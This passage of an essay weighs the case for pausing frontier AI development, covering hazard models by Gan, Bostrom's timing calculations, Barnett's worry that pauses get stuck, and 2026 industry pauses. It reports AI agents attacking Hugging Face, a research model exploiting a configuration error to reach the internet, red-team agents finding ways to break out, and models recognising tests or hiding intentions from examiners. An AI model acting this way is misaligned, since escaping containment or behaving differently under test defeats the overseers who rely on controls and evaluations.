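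A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. The developer accumulates computing power while it waits, then spends less time at the most dangerous levels. This result assumes that moving twice as fast only doubles the monthly step hazard, which people who worry about hardware overhang would reject.

Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the hazard below a limit and to delay progress by no more than a year. In the scenario, the limit is about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from the last model in the period would be 57 times the combined limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so the total is at least 17.2 months. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18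 plus the year of delay. If research were less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

### Safety research without stronger models

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would stall safety research. Researchers rarely get a complex system right on the first attempt, so they need to test an idea, see what goes wrong and try again. A pause would limit them to testing models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which she thought researchers could already align fairly well.

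Belrose's main evidence was historical. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they spent much of their time on theory and philosophical argument. Belrose thought this work had achieved very little and might have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. Real progress came with better models, as when developers turned hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Since the same work often makes models both safer and more useful, she doubted that safety research could do well while capability research was paused.

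She was also optimistic about what researchers could do with stronger models. Developers can read and change every number inside an AI model, whereas nobody can see most of what happens in a human brain, let alone adjust each connection. She argued that training would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, because such a plan doesn't improve the model's scores.

People who replied to Belrose questioned whether good behaviour in training would carry over to new situations. One pointed out that researchers had no reliable way to tell a model that behaves well everywhere from one that has only learned to behave well in training. Belrose answered that language models already seemed to handle unfamiliar situations well.

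Later events have supported each side on different points. Amodei's concession that it was too early to slow down in 2023 supports Belrose. But Astra could often recognise a test, so its testers faced a version of the problem raised in that reply. Belrose's confidence that alignment was going well looks harder to defend for models like Astra, although researchers could study the problem in practice only because someone had built such models.

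Her historical comparison is also weaker as an argument against a pause now, because researchers could still study today's models, whereas researchers in 2019 had no capable models to study. Her objection would eventually apply, but only after researchers had learned most of what they could from today's models.

Gan's model allows for part of Belrose's argument, and Nick Bostrom's work on timing also allows for a later pause to be worth more. In Gan's model, if AI improvements make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn from the weakest models no longer applies to the strongest, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves from the start to month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for pausing at the start and 75 per cent for not pausing. So, if Gan's other numbers are roughly right, this part of Belrose's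 argument affects when to pause more than whether to pause. Her stronger claim, that research would stall, would undermine those numbers.

How fast researchers are learning from existing models is therefore a central question, and it is hard to answer. Gan says that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, say we urgently need better tools to evaluate the safety of advanced AI. Without them, researchers could publish a great deal during a pause and still not know whether they had made the next model safer.

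Neel Nanda works at Google DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He is optimistic that researchers can use it to "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in James Henry's 2026 blog post *Whatever the Odds*). He doesn't think any current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, though he thinks interpretability is worth the investment for earlier systems. If he is right, a pause could easily produce a reason to keep waiting, but would be much less likely to produce convincing evidence that going on was safe.

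### When the answers come too late

Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, thinks people will have to decide without the most important answers. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent. The figure, which he doesn't claim is precise, reflects several basic disagreements about the future and safety of AI. He doesn't expect anyone to settle them before it is too late to change course, and he wants a pause now.

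Irving's reasoning is partly that learning may become harder just when it matters most. As long as models are less intelligent than people, humans can usually judge their work and correct their mistakes. Once models surpass people, he expects them to determine more and more of the feedback that developers use to train the next ones. Good results on weaker models might then be weak evidence about stronger ones, and Acemoglu and Lensman's uneventful years would be much less reassuring. He also thinks little time is left. According to Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years.

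Belrose would answer that progress is likely to be gradual, with each model only a little more capable than the last, so developers can use well-tested models to help align new ones. She and the pessimists agree that sudden jumps are very dangerous because they leave no time to notice and correct mistakes, but they disagree about whether such jumps are likely without a pause.

Irving says only that the answers won't come before it is too late, and a pause could have option value even if he is right, because it would postpone that moment. Researchers would have longer to settle the disagreements using weaker models, and Irving's own organisation, Resolution, works on aligning superintelligence. A pause would have little option value if nobody knew more at the end of it, but Irving's claim doesn't imply that.

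Someone who shares his estimate also has less need of option value as a reason to wait. Under the invented payoffs used earlier to illustrate option value, building a system now that has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous is worth −200, so developers should hold back even if they expect to learn nothing. The same estimate makes it harder to justify ending the pause, because building would become worthwhile only if researchers had a test that caught at least 84 per cent of dangerous systems without rejecting safe ones. Someone who started with a 10 per cent estimate would be willing to build without a test.

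## How do the deaths caused by delay compare with the risk of catastrophe?

The earlier examples used invented numbers for the harm caused by delay. The greatest harm may be the deaths of people whom advanced AI would have cured. Each of these deaths is as final as a death in an AI catastrophe, so this version of the symmetry objection is particularly hard to answer.

### Deaths in a year of delay

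The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. He assumes that superintelligence, if it went well, would reduce everyone's risk of dying to that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 1 in 1,400 a year. At that rate, a world of 8 billion people would still have just under 6 million deaths a year, mostly from external causes such as accidents.

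The argument assumes that about 56 million of the 62 million yearly deaths are preventable, including nearly all deaths from old age. This is much bolder than claiming that AI will speed up cancer research.

Extinction would kill all 8 billion people. If every death counts equally, the 56 million deaths caused by a year's delay are equivalent to a 0.7-percentage-point chance of extinction, so the delay saves lives on balance if it reduces that chance by more than 0.7 points. A month's delay has to reduce it by only about 0.06 points. In Gan's scenario, a one-month pause at the start lowered the chance of catastrophe by roughly three points, so it would easily be worthwhile if the catastrophe was extinction. But someone who thinks a year of research would lower the risk by only 0.1 points should conclude that the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

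This comparison leaves out future generations. It also assumes that a year's delay in building superintelligence postpones every cure by a year, although medical researchers could use existing AI in the meantime.

### Bostrom's go/no-go calculation

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he estimates that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He gets this by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73, and rounding. With it, a yearly death rate of 1 in 1,400 gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching increases the average expected lifespan when

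(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

The acceptable risk remains high under less optimistic assumptions. It would be 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, and 67 per cent if superintelligence also made life twice as good.

Bostrom compares deciding whether to build superintelligence to a heart patient's choice between a dangerous operation and a disease that will eventually be fatal. He objects to the comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is not already dying. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

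Average lifespan would rise at any risk below 97 per cent, but that does not show that the gamble is a good one. At a risk of 96 per cent, people would have a 4 per cent chance of living about 1,400 years and would otherwise die at once. The average would be about 56 years, more than the 40 they can expect now, but few people would accept that gamble.

### Safety progress, discounting and extra years

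In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Meanwhile, 2.5 per cent of the people still alive die each year, which corresponds to an average remaining life of 40 years. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, but about 21 per cent of the people alive at the start have died.

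Long delays are best only when the risk is high and research reduces it fairly slowly. If research is very fast, a short delay is enough to make the risk small. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the delay while the risk barely falls, so it is better to launch at once unless the risk is so high that launching is never worthwhile.

Bostrom then adds three refinements:

- He discounts later years by 3 per cent a year. A year of life a century from now then counts for only about 5 per cent as much as a year now, so a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 present years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. In the go/no-go choice, this lowers the acceptable risk from 97 to 44 per cent.
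- He assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life today, which makes people more impatient to get there.
- He assumes that extra years become less valuable as people have more of them. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once.

This table shows how long it is best to wait if research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year. The figures come from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each row adds an assumption to those above it.

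| Assumption added | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life afterwards is twice as good | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

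Even the most cautious of these policies leaves a large risk. With all the assumptions in the table and an initial risk of 50 per cent, developers would launch while the chance of killing everyone was still 21 per cent. The results can also change abruptly. If research reduced a 50 per cent risk by only 1 per cent a year, the best delay would go from zero to 29 years, back to zero and then to 4.4 years as Bostrom added the same assumptions.

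The constant death rate also exaggerates how many deaths a short delay would cause. A rate of 2.5 per cent would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, more than three times the actual number. Forty years is a reasonable average for people's remaining lifespan, but half the world is younger than about 30, so relatively few people will die in the next few years. Putting the actual death rate of about 0.8 per cent into Bostrom's formula raises the best delay for a 20 per cent initial risk, in the first row of the table, from 8 months to about 11 years. The true best delay would be slightly shorter, because people's risk of dying rises as they age.

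### Priority to the worse off

Bostrom argues that prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, would favour an earlier launch, though he gives no figures for this. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them would die before a safer one.

The highest acceptable risk can differ greatly between people. With the same 3 per cent discount rate and no improvement in the quality of life, someone who expects to live five more years would gain from an immediate launch at any risk below 87 per cent. For someone who expects to live 60 more years, the limit would be 34 per cent.

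Bostrom considers the view that people have had a full life by about 70, which would give more weight to the young and favour a longer delay. He rejects it, partly because he thinks people dislike the idea of extreme old age mainly for the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

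This is a good reply to anyone who thinks life after 70 has little value. But a prioritarian could also be most concerned about the children who would die in a failed launch, because they would have had the shortest lives. Bostrom mostly judges who is worst off by how people's lives would go without superintelligence, so his argument gives these children little extra weight.

### A short pause before deployment

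So far, Bostrom has assumed that safety research makes steady progress. He thinks it would speed up once developers had a finished system to study, because they could test it under controlled conditions, change it directly and use it to help with the research. Later, progress would slow as they ran out of easy improvements.

In one of his scenarios, developers are five years from a system they could deploy, and research reduces the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. Once the system exists, the rate rises to 70 per cent a year for about 3.6 months, then falls to 25 per cent for a year, 5 per cent for five years and eventually 2 per cent. Research cuts the risk by about 30 per cent in the first 3.6 months and by nearly half in the first 1.3 years. Another five years would remove less than a quarter of the remaining risk.

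A short pause at this stage therefore brings most of the benefit of a long one. Under all the assumptions in the table above, the best pause is about nine months if the initial risk is 20 per cent and 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent. If developers could also choose how quickly to finish the system, they should finish it at once in both cases and then pause for 1.3 years. They would deploy it 1.3 years from now, compared with about six years if they could not speed up. Bostrom sums up his advice to finish quickly and then pause as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but at an initial risk of 80 per cent developers should not speed up at all.

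He also lets developers test the system during the pause and decide what to do as the results come in. The tests are weak, since a system with a 20 per cent risk fails only 20 per cent of the time. In one scenario, testing still shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers can launch early if a system keeps passing, but in another it lengthens the wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years. Developers benefit from testing in both cases, as the theory of option value would predict.

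The argument resembles Belrose's view that safety researchers need capable models to study. But nobody has measured how quickly research would progress with a finished superintelligence, so the case for hurrying to build one rests on an assumption. It also depends on developers keeping the system secure throughout the pause. If the system was likely to escape or be stolen, finishing it sooner would bring forward much of the danger that the pause was supposed to reduce.

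Bostrom doesn't claim to show what governments should do. His paper leaves out future generations, and he points out that nobody can simply choose when superintelligence arrives. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Would success bring long life?

The 97 per cent figure assumes that a successful launch would certainly bring very long lives. Bostrom considers 1,400 years a conservative estimate, because superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infections. But ageing may be harder to reverse than he expects, or the people who control the technology may not share it. This table shows how the go/no-go result changes if there is a chance that success leaves life expectancy at 40 years, assuming no improvement in the quality of life.

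| Chance that success brings long life | Acceptable risk without discounting | Acceptable risk with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

Without discounting, even a small chance of living 1,400 years is so valuable that doubts about it make little difference, but those doubts matter a great deal once the future is discounted. Someone who gives long life a 10 per cent chance and discounts the future at 3 per cent should refuse any risk of catastrophe above 7 per cent, even if the only alternative is never building superintelligence.

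Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. In Bostrom's five-year scenario with an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best pause would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system was ready, whether or not anyone deployed it. He accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a long delay, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

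One version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if someone builds superintelligence reasonably soon. The forum version calls this only "plausible", which is easier to defend.

### Wealth and longer lives in Jones's model

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and people should accept much more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

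A simplified example with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose AI increases incomes by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing extinction. After T years, society stops using it and keeps the higher income. Let c be income as a multiple of today's and v(c) the value of a year of life at that income, with v(1) = 6. Society should choose T to maximise

e^(−0.01T) × v(c), where c = e^(0.1T).

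If the value of life is v(c) = 6 + ln c, so that each doubling of income c adds the same amount, society should use AI for 40 years. By then people would be about 55 times richer, and the total risk of extinction would have reached 33 per cent.

If each doubling of income adds half as much to the value of a year of life as the previous one, v(c) = 7 − 1/c. Society should stop after 4.5 years, when incomes have risen by 57 per cent and the total risk has reached 4.4 per cent. People in this case are already well off, and even unlimited wealth could raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7.

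Longer lives change the result because people gain extra years as well as better ones. In a single gamble on AI, people with the second set of preferences should accept an extinction risk of up to 14 per cent for unlimited wealth alone. If AI would also double their life expectancy, they should accept up to 57 per cent.

Someone who expects AI mainly to make people richer has much less reason to accept a risk of extinction than someone who expects it to cure ageing. Jones's model and Bostrom's both imply that medical benefits are the strongest reason to hurry.

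### Future people and consent

Bostrom's calculations use a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. This surprised people who knew his earlier work on extinction, including his 2003 argument that very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future people. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, says in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper came as a shock. He accepts that Bostrom states the restriction openly, but thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later.

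The restriction makes a large difference. Bostrom notes that his probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, so the go/no-go calculation treats a 20 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 1.6 billion people. But in the second case the survivors could have children and rebuild. Anyone who cares even slightly about whether humanity continues therefore has a reason to think the first is worse.

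In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. One reader objected that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality. Even modest gambles become very dangerous when repeated. If ten generations each took a 10 per cent risk of extinction, humanity would have about a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten gambles.

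Readers also pointed out that people alive today care about the future of humanity, so an analysis of their interests should include that concern. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on problems such as nuclear waste and climate change than on benefits for current citizens. That shows governments give future people less weight than present people, but not that they give them none.

Häggström similarly complains that Bostrom concentrates on people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He expects the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, so this is a guess. Bostrom uses health research to estimate how people value extra years, but that research concerns individual lifespans, not gambles with everyone's life.

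Häggström also criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint on the forum that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but other people can still analyse the risks to help the patient choose. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that a favourable result wouldn't entitle a company to launch superintelligence on its own authority.

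A majority vote would not remove the conflict between people with different amounts of time left to live. Older voters might approve a risk that was against most children's interests, or younger voters might choose a delay that many sick people would not survive.

### Blocking a cure and causing a death

Supporters of a pause can reply that a disease kills the people who die waiting for a cure, whereas developers would be responsible for killing the victims of a failed launch. Most people think killing is worse than failing to save someone. If they are right, Bostrom's comparison of lifespans leaves out an important moral difference.

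This reply works best for a company that pauses its own research. It is like a scientist who retires a year before they would have found a cure. Patients may wish the scientist had carried on, but few people would accuse the scientist of killing them.

A government that bans everyone from developing advanced AI stops others from helping, which goes further than declining to help. Someone who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns is to blame for the death, even though the sea killed the swimmer. Similarly, if the banned research would have produced a cure, the government bears some responsibility for the deaths that cure would have prevented.

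However, it is sometimes justifiable to block a rescue that endangers others. Police could reasonably stop an ambulance driver from speeding through a crowded market, even if the patient then died, but not if the chance of hitting someone were one in a billion. Similarly, a ban on superintelligence might be justified if the risk of catastrophe were serious, but might wrong the people who died waiting if the risk were negligible.

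The example differs from superintelligence, where everyone on Earth is both the patient and a member of the crowd. Bostrom's surgery comparison is closer in this respect. But a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would probably extend the patient's life. This supports Häggström's demand for consent. Yet people with fatal diseases have not consented to a ban either. If both launching and banning required everyone's agreement, neither would be permissible, much as the strong precautionary principle forbids every choice.

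People could give some weight to the distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them without ignoring the deaths from delay. Suppose a death that developers cause counts ten times as much as one that a ban fails to prevent. A year's delay would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points, instead of 0.7. If blocking a cure is as bad as killing, the threshold stays at 0.7. Someone who expects a year of safety research to reduce the risk by several points would favour the delay in either case, while someone who expects a reduction of 0.3 points would favour it only with the tenfold weighting.

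## Can a pause on AI be lifted once it is in place?

The longer a delay lasts, the more deaths it causes. On Bostrom's assumptions, a one-year pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused. If it lasted thirty years instead, it would have to lower that chance by about 21 points. Bostrom warns that governments might introduce a short moratorium to let safety work catch up and then never end it, either by turning it into a formal ban or by repeatedly extending it.

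In 2023 Matthew Barnett put the chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by at least ten years, compared with a free market, at between 10 and 50 per cent. His range takes into account that governments may never restrict AI much, so the chance that a pause gets stuck once it exists (the s of the earlier example) could be higher. For example, if the chance of any serious restriction were 50 per cent, an overall figure of 25 per cent would mean that half of such restrictions got stuck.

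### How a temporary pause could become permanent

A legislature could ban advanced AI outright, but Barnett also describes less direct ways that governments could block it. They could extend a pause that was meant to be short, or an agency could leave AI development legal but set rules too strict for anyone to follow. Barnett thinks something like this happened to American nuclear power, because regulators could keep adding requirements with no obvious limit. Regulators also have an incentive to be strict, because people will blame an agency that approves a dangerous model, but hardly anyone will blame it if its rules prevent a cure from being found.

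Barnett expects governments to extend a pause by default, because many people worry that an AI system could hide its intentions even from someone examining it closely. If developers had to prove that a system was not doing this, he doubts they could do it in six months and thinks it might take decades. Nanda thinks interpretability can reveal misalignment but not rule it out, which supports Barnett's doubt. Hardware overhang could make a pause even harder to lift, because governments might grow more afraid of a sudden jump in capabilities with each year the pause lasted.

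A taboo could keep a pause in place even without strict rules. Few politicians would gain by defending human cloning, for example. Barnett adds that people who want to protect their jobs, or who dislike change, could take over a campaign that began with concerns about safety.

One reader of Bostrom's paper replied that a successful pause would make further progress taboo, and that governments would lift the pause once there was a global consensus that AI was safe or worth the risk. But a taboo strong enough to discourage secret projects would also make that consensus much harder to reach, and any large country that refused to join the consensus could keep the pause going.

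Barnett also fears that whoever enforces a pause would keep the power to do so. A country that broke away and built advanced AI could become enormously rich, so he doubts that a pause could last more than a few decades without something like a world government. He points out that governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, where a country gains much less by breaking away. Enforcement would also become more intrusive as training became cheaper. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, the price could return to its old level in about ten years. After that, inspectors would have to watch far more people.

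Such a regime could do damage that outlasts the pause. Barnett gives the example of East Germany, where decades of communist rule still affect how people vote. The reader who replied to Bostrom thought this fear exaggerated, because governments control nuclear material and chemical weapons without totalitarianism, and large data centres are no harder to control at present. That is a good answer for the next few years, but it is less reassuring if the pause lasts until training needs only a few ordinary computers.

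Barnett's argument about enforcement also implies that a pause is less likely to get stuck. If a pause can last for decades only under a global police state, and governments probably won't create one, then most long pauses will collapse. He acknowledges that the need for a world government may show that an indefinite pause is infeasible rather than that it would be terrible. Individual countries could still get stuck in a pause while others continued to develop AI.

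### Would investors come back?

AI development might not resume even after a pause is legally lifted. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues that cheaper computation and growing investment drive AI progress. Cheaper computation helps in the long run, but investment matters more in the short run and depends on momentum, borrowing costs and market sentiment. wolajacy thinks investors' confidence will be hard to regain once lost, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long slump in funding and interest.

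AI funding slumped in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and eventually recovered both times. Cheaper computation would also reduce the amount of money needed. Suppose a training run costs $10 billion today and large investors never come back. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, the same run will cost about $40 million in 20 years, even without better algorithms. Many universities and medium-sized companies could pay that. The price might fall more slowly, because AI companies' spending on chips now helps to finance better ones. But wolajacy's argument makes a delay of one or two decades much more plausible than a permanent end to progress.

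A pause on training might not drive investors away either. Paul, a fund manager at the Polish investment firm Superfund, says in the comment *Hamulec na AI* that if existing models are already good enough, spending may shift from building larger ones to using existing ones across the economy. That would still require a great deal of computing power. Investors can also lose confidence without a pause. *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026), a newsletter by an early-stage investor, describes an AI market that was already "nosediving" in November and attributes the fall to unsustainable spending on data centres. This supports wolajacy's claim that investment is fragile, but it also means that avoiding a pause wouldn't necessarily protect it.

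Three weeks before wolajacy's post, Katja Grace (2026) wrote in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the risk of a pause on AI lasting an extremely long time is low. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is so valuable, she says, people are not going to forget about it.

Grace is probably right about forgetting, but people can remember a technology and still be unable to use it, as in her earlier example of the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted about thirty years. The ban did end, which supports her view that "forever" is unlikely. But a thirty-year pause will still seem a disaster to someone mainly concerned about people dying of curable diseases, though it may hardly matter to someone more worried about permanent stagnation, which some philosophers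 count as an existential catastrophe.

### What happened to earlier moratoria

Barnett's main evidence is historical. He divides moratoria into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. This table includes several of his cases and also Italy's ban on ChatGPT.

| Restriction | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, which combine genes from different organisms | Scientists agreed to stop in July 1974 | Lifted: US guidelines allowed most of the work from June 1976 |
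| US funding for some gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous | October 2014 | Lifted in December 2017 |
| ChatGPT in Italy | The privacy regulator acted at the end of March 2023 | Lifted after about four weeks |
| German nuclear power | Three-month halt at older reactors in March 2011 | Lasting: parliament voted for a phase-out that summer, and the last reactors closed in April 2023 |
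| New US nuclear plants | No formal moratorium | Lasting: total capacity has been nearly flat since 1990 |
| Heritable human gene editing, which changes the genes of future children | Various national laws; in 2015 an international summit called it irresponsible for the time being | Lasting: many countries still ban it |

The restrictions that ended were mostly narrow, and someone clearly had the authority to end them. Italy's regulator gave OpenAI demands about privacy and children's access, and let the service resume once OpenAI had met enough of them. After the recombinant DNA moratorium, American officials relaxed their guidelines from the late 1970s as the feared accidents did not happen. Regulation therefore does not always become stricter, but a restriction may return after it is lifted. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function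 research.

The pauses that lasted are weaker evidence that a pause can't be lifted than they seem. Germany had already decided around 2000 to phase out nuclear power, and extended its reactors' operating lives only in 2010. When the three-month halt after the Fukushima accident became lasting, the country was therefore returning to an older policy. In the United States, high construction costs, cheap gas and slow growth in electricity demand also discouraged new reactors, though people still argue about how much of the cost was due to regulation. Most scientists in the field still think gene editing is too dangerous to use on embryos that will become children. A restriction that lasts because the danger remains is doing what its supporters wanted, so it isn't evidence that restrictions stay in place after the reasons for them are gone.

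Barnett also counts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests as one that became permanent, because a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground. That ban has lasted, but the moratorium itself had collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks.

The table does not establish that about half of all pauses get stuck, because Barnett chose well-known cases, and a restriction that lasts for decades has more time to become well known than one lifted after a month. Different cases would give a very different result. American regulators grounded the DC-10 airliner for about five weeks in 1979, the Boeing 787 for about three months in 2013 and the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months from 2019, and all of them flew again. A list of bans on chemical weapons, leaded petrol and human cloning would suggest that restrictions never end.

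Past restrictions on other technologies help show what tends to end a restriction. When airliners were grounded, airlines had paid for the planes and wanted them back, and engineers could identify and fix the fault. A pause on AI would face similar pressure, since powerful companies and millions of users would push for it to end. But safety would be harder to establish, because nobody knows how to show that a much more capable model is safe. Electricity companies that couldn't build reactors could burn gas instead, so most people hardly noticed the loss. Existing AI models might similarly reduce the pressure to resume training.

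### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have paused parts of their work several times. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI (2026) announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI did this to secure its research systems after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until smaller runs had provided more evidence of alignment, but didn't say how much evidence would be enough. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* at the end of August that it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

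OpenAI's next pause, in September, has also ended. It began after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of its systems. They found several ways to do so, and the company fixed the flaws before it resumed training. It did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review of OpenAI's systems and had not verified that the company had fixed them.

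One restriction has outlasted the pause. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company will now train its most advanced models without access to the live internet. OpenAI says this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not described those safeguards. Barnett's ratchet could begin this way, although OpenAI says training doesn't need the live internet, which would make this rule easy to keep.

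Governments have loosened restrictions this year too. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models, including Claude Fable 5, off the market. The restriction lasted twenty days, according to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI before most of them had taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The delay shows that lawmakers can retreat under pressure, but it doesn't show that governments would lift a pause, since these rules never stopped anyone from training a model.

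These pauses are weak evidence about how easily governments could end a treaty. When OpenAI pauses, its managers can restart training whenever they like and have strong commercial reasons to do so. Eleven days is too short for a taboo to form or for investors to leave. The conditions for restarting were also fairly easy to meet, because engineers can close a route to the internet much sooner than anyone can solve alignment. If anything, these pauses suggest that a company working alone may resume too early.

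The suspension of Claude Fable is a slightly better comparison, since a government imposed it. Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, complains that officials kept changing their reasons for the ban, which should have made it hard for Anthropic to satisfy them. The ban still ended within about three weeks. But a single administration had imposed it and could lift it without asking a legislature or a foreign government.

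### Why some people want a pause that is hard to lift

Shapira, who hosts a YouTube channel about the dangers of AI, welcomed the ban because it set a precedent for pausing AI, even though he thought the government had handled it like "a clown show". Other supporters of a pause want to make it difficult to end. Sunstein calls the benefit they want "precommitment value", which Ulysses gained by giving up his freedom of movement. A government might similarly fear that its successor would give in to the AI companies after a few quiet years.

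Precommitment matters even more between rivals. If either the United States or China could resume large training runs within a week, its promise to pause would give the other little reassurance. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, an interview with the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, describes a plan to build the commitment into hardware. Factories would switch from making chips that can train the most advanced models to making chips that can only run existing ones. Inspectors would monitor the older chips in the meantime. Holliday calls the result a "temporary but durable" stop, lasting perhaps ten years. He and Fithian assume that both countries would want it.

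Breaking an agreement to stop making training chips would be slow and conspicuous, because training a model can take so many of them. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. The plan would also reduce hardware overhang, because the chips that companies bought during the pause would be almost useless for training. But governments that wanted to end the pause for good reasons would face the same delay as a government that wanted to cheat. Even if researchers solved alignment in the third year, factories would need time to start making training chips again.

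A pause that is easier to lift preserves more option value but reassures a rival less. People who defend a durable pause therefore can't rely on option value in the same way as people who defend a short one. They have to justify it mainly by the catastrophes it would prevent and the agreement it would make possible.

Grace complains that people who worry a pause would never be lifted seem to trust the present generation much more than future ones, since they would give up a great deal to keep the decision with people alive today. They expect future governments to be too timid. The same complaint applies to people who expect future governments to be too reckless and want a pause that those governments can't easily lift.

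### Expiry dates and conditions for resuming

Legislators can reduce the risk that a pause gets stuck by giving it an expiry date, so that it ends unless they vote to renew it. This sometimes works. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 when Congress didn't renew it. But in 2015 Congress attached a clause to a spending bill that stopped regulators from considering trials of heritable gene editing. The clause expires with each year's funding, and Congress has repeatedly renewed it.

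How long an international pause lasts depends heavily on who has to agree to end it. Suppose two governments review a pause every year, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to end it, independently of the other and of earlier years. This table shows how likely the pause is to survive.

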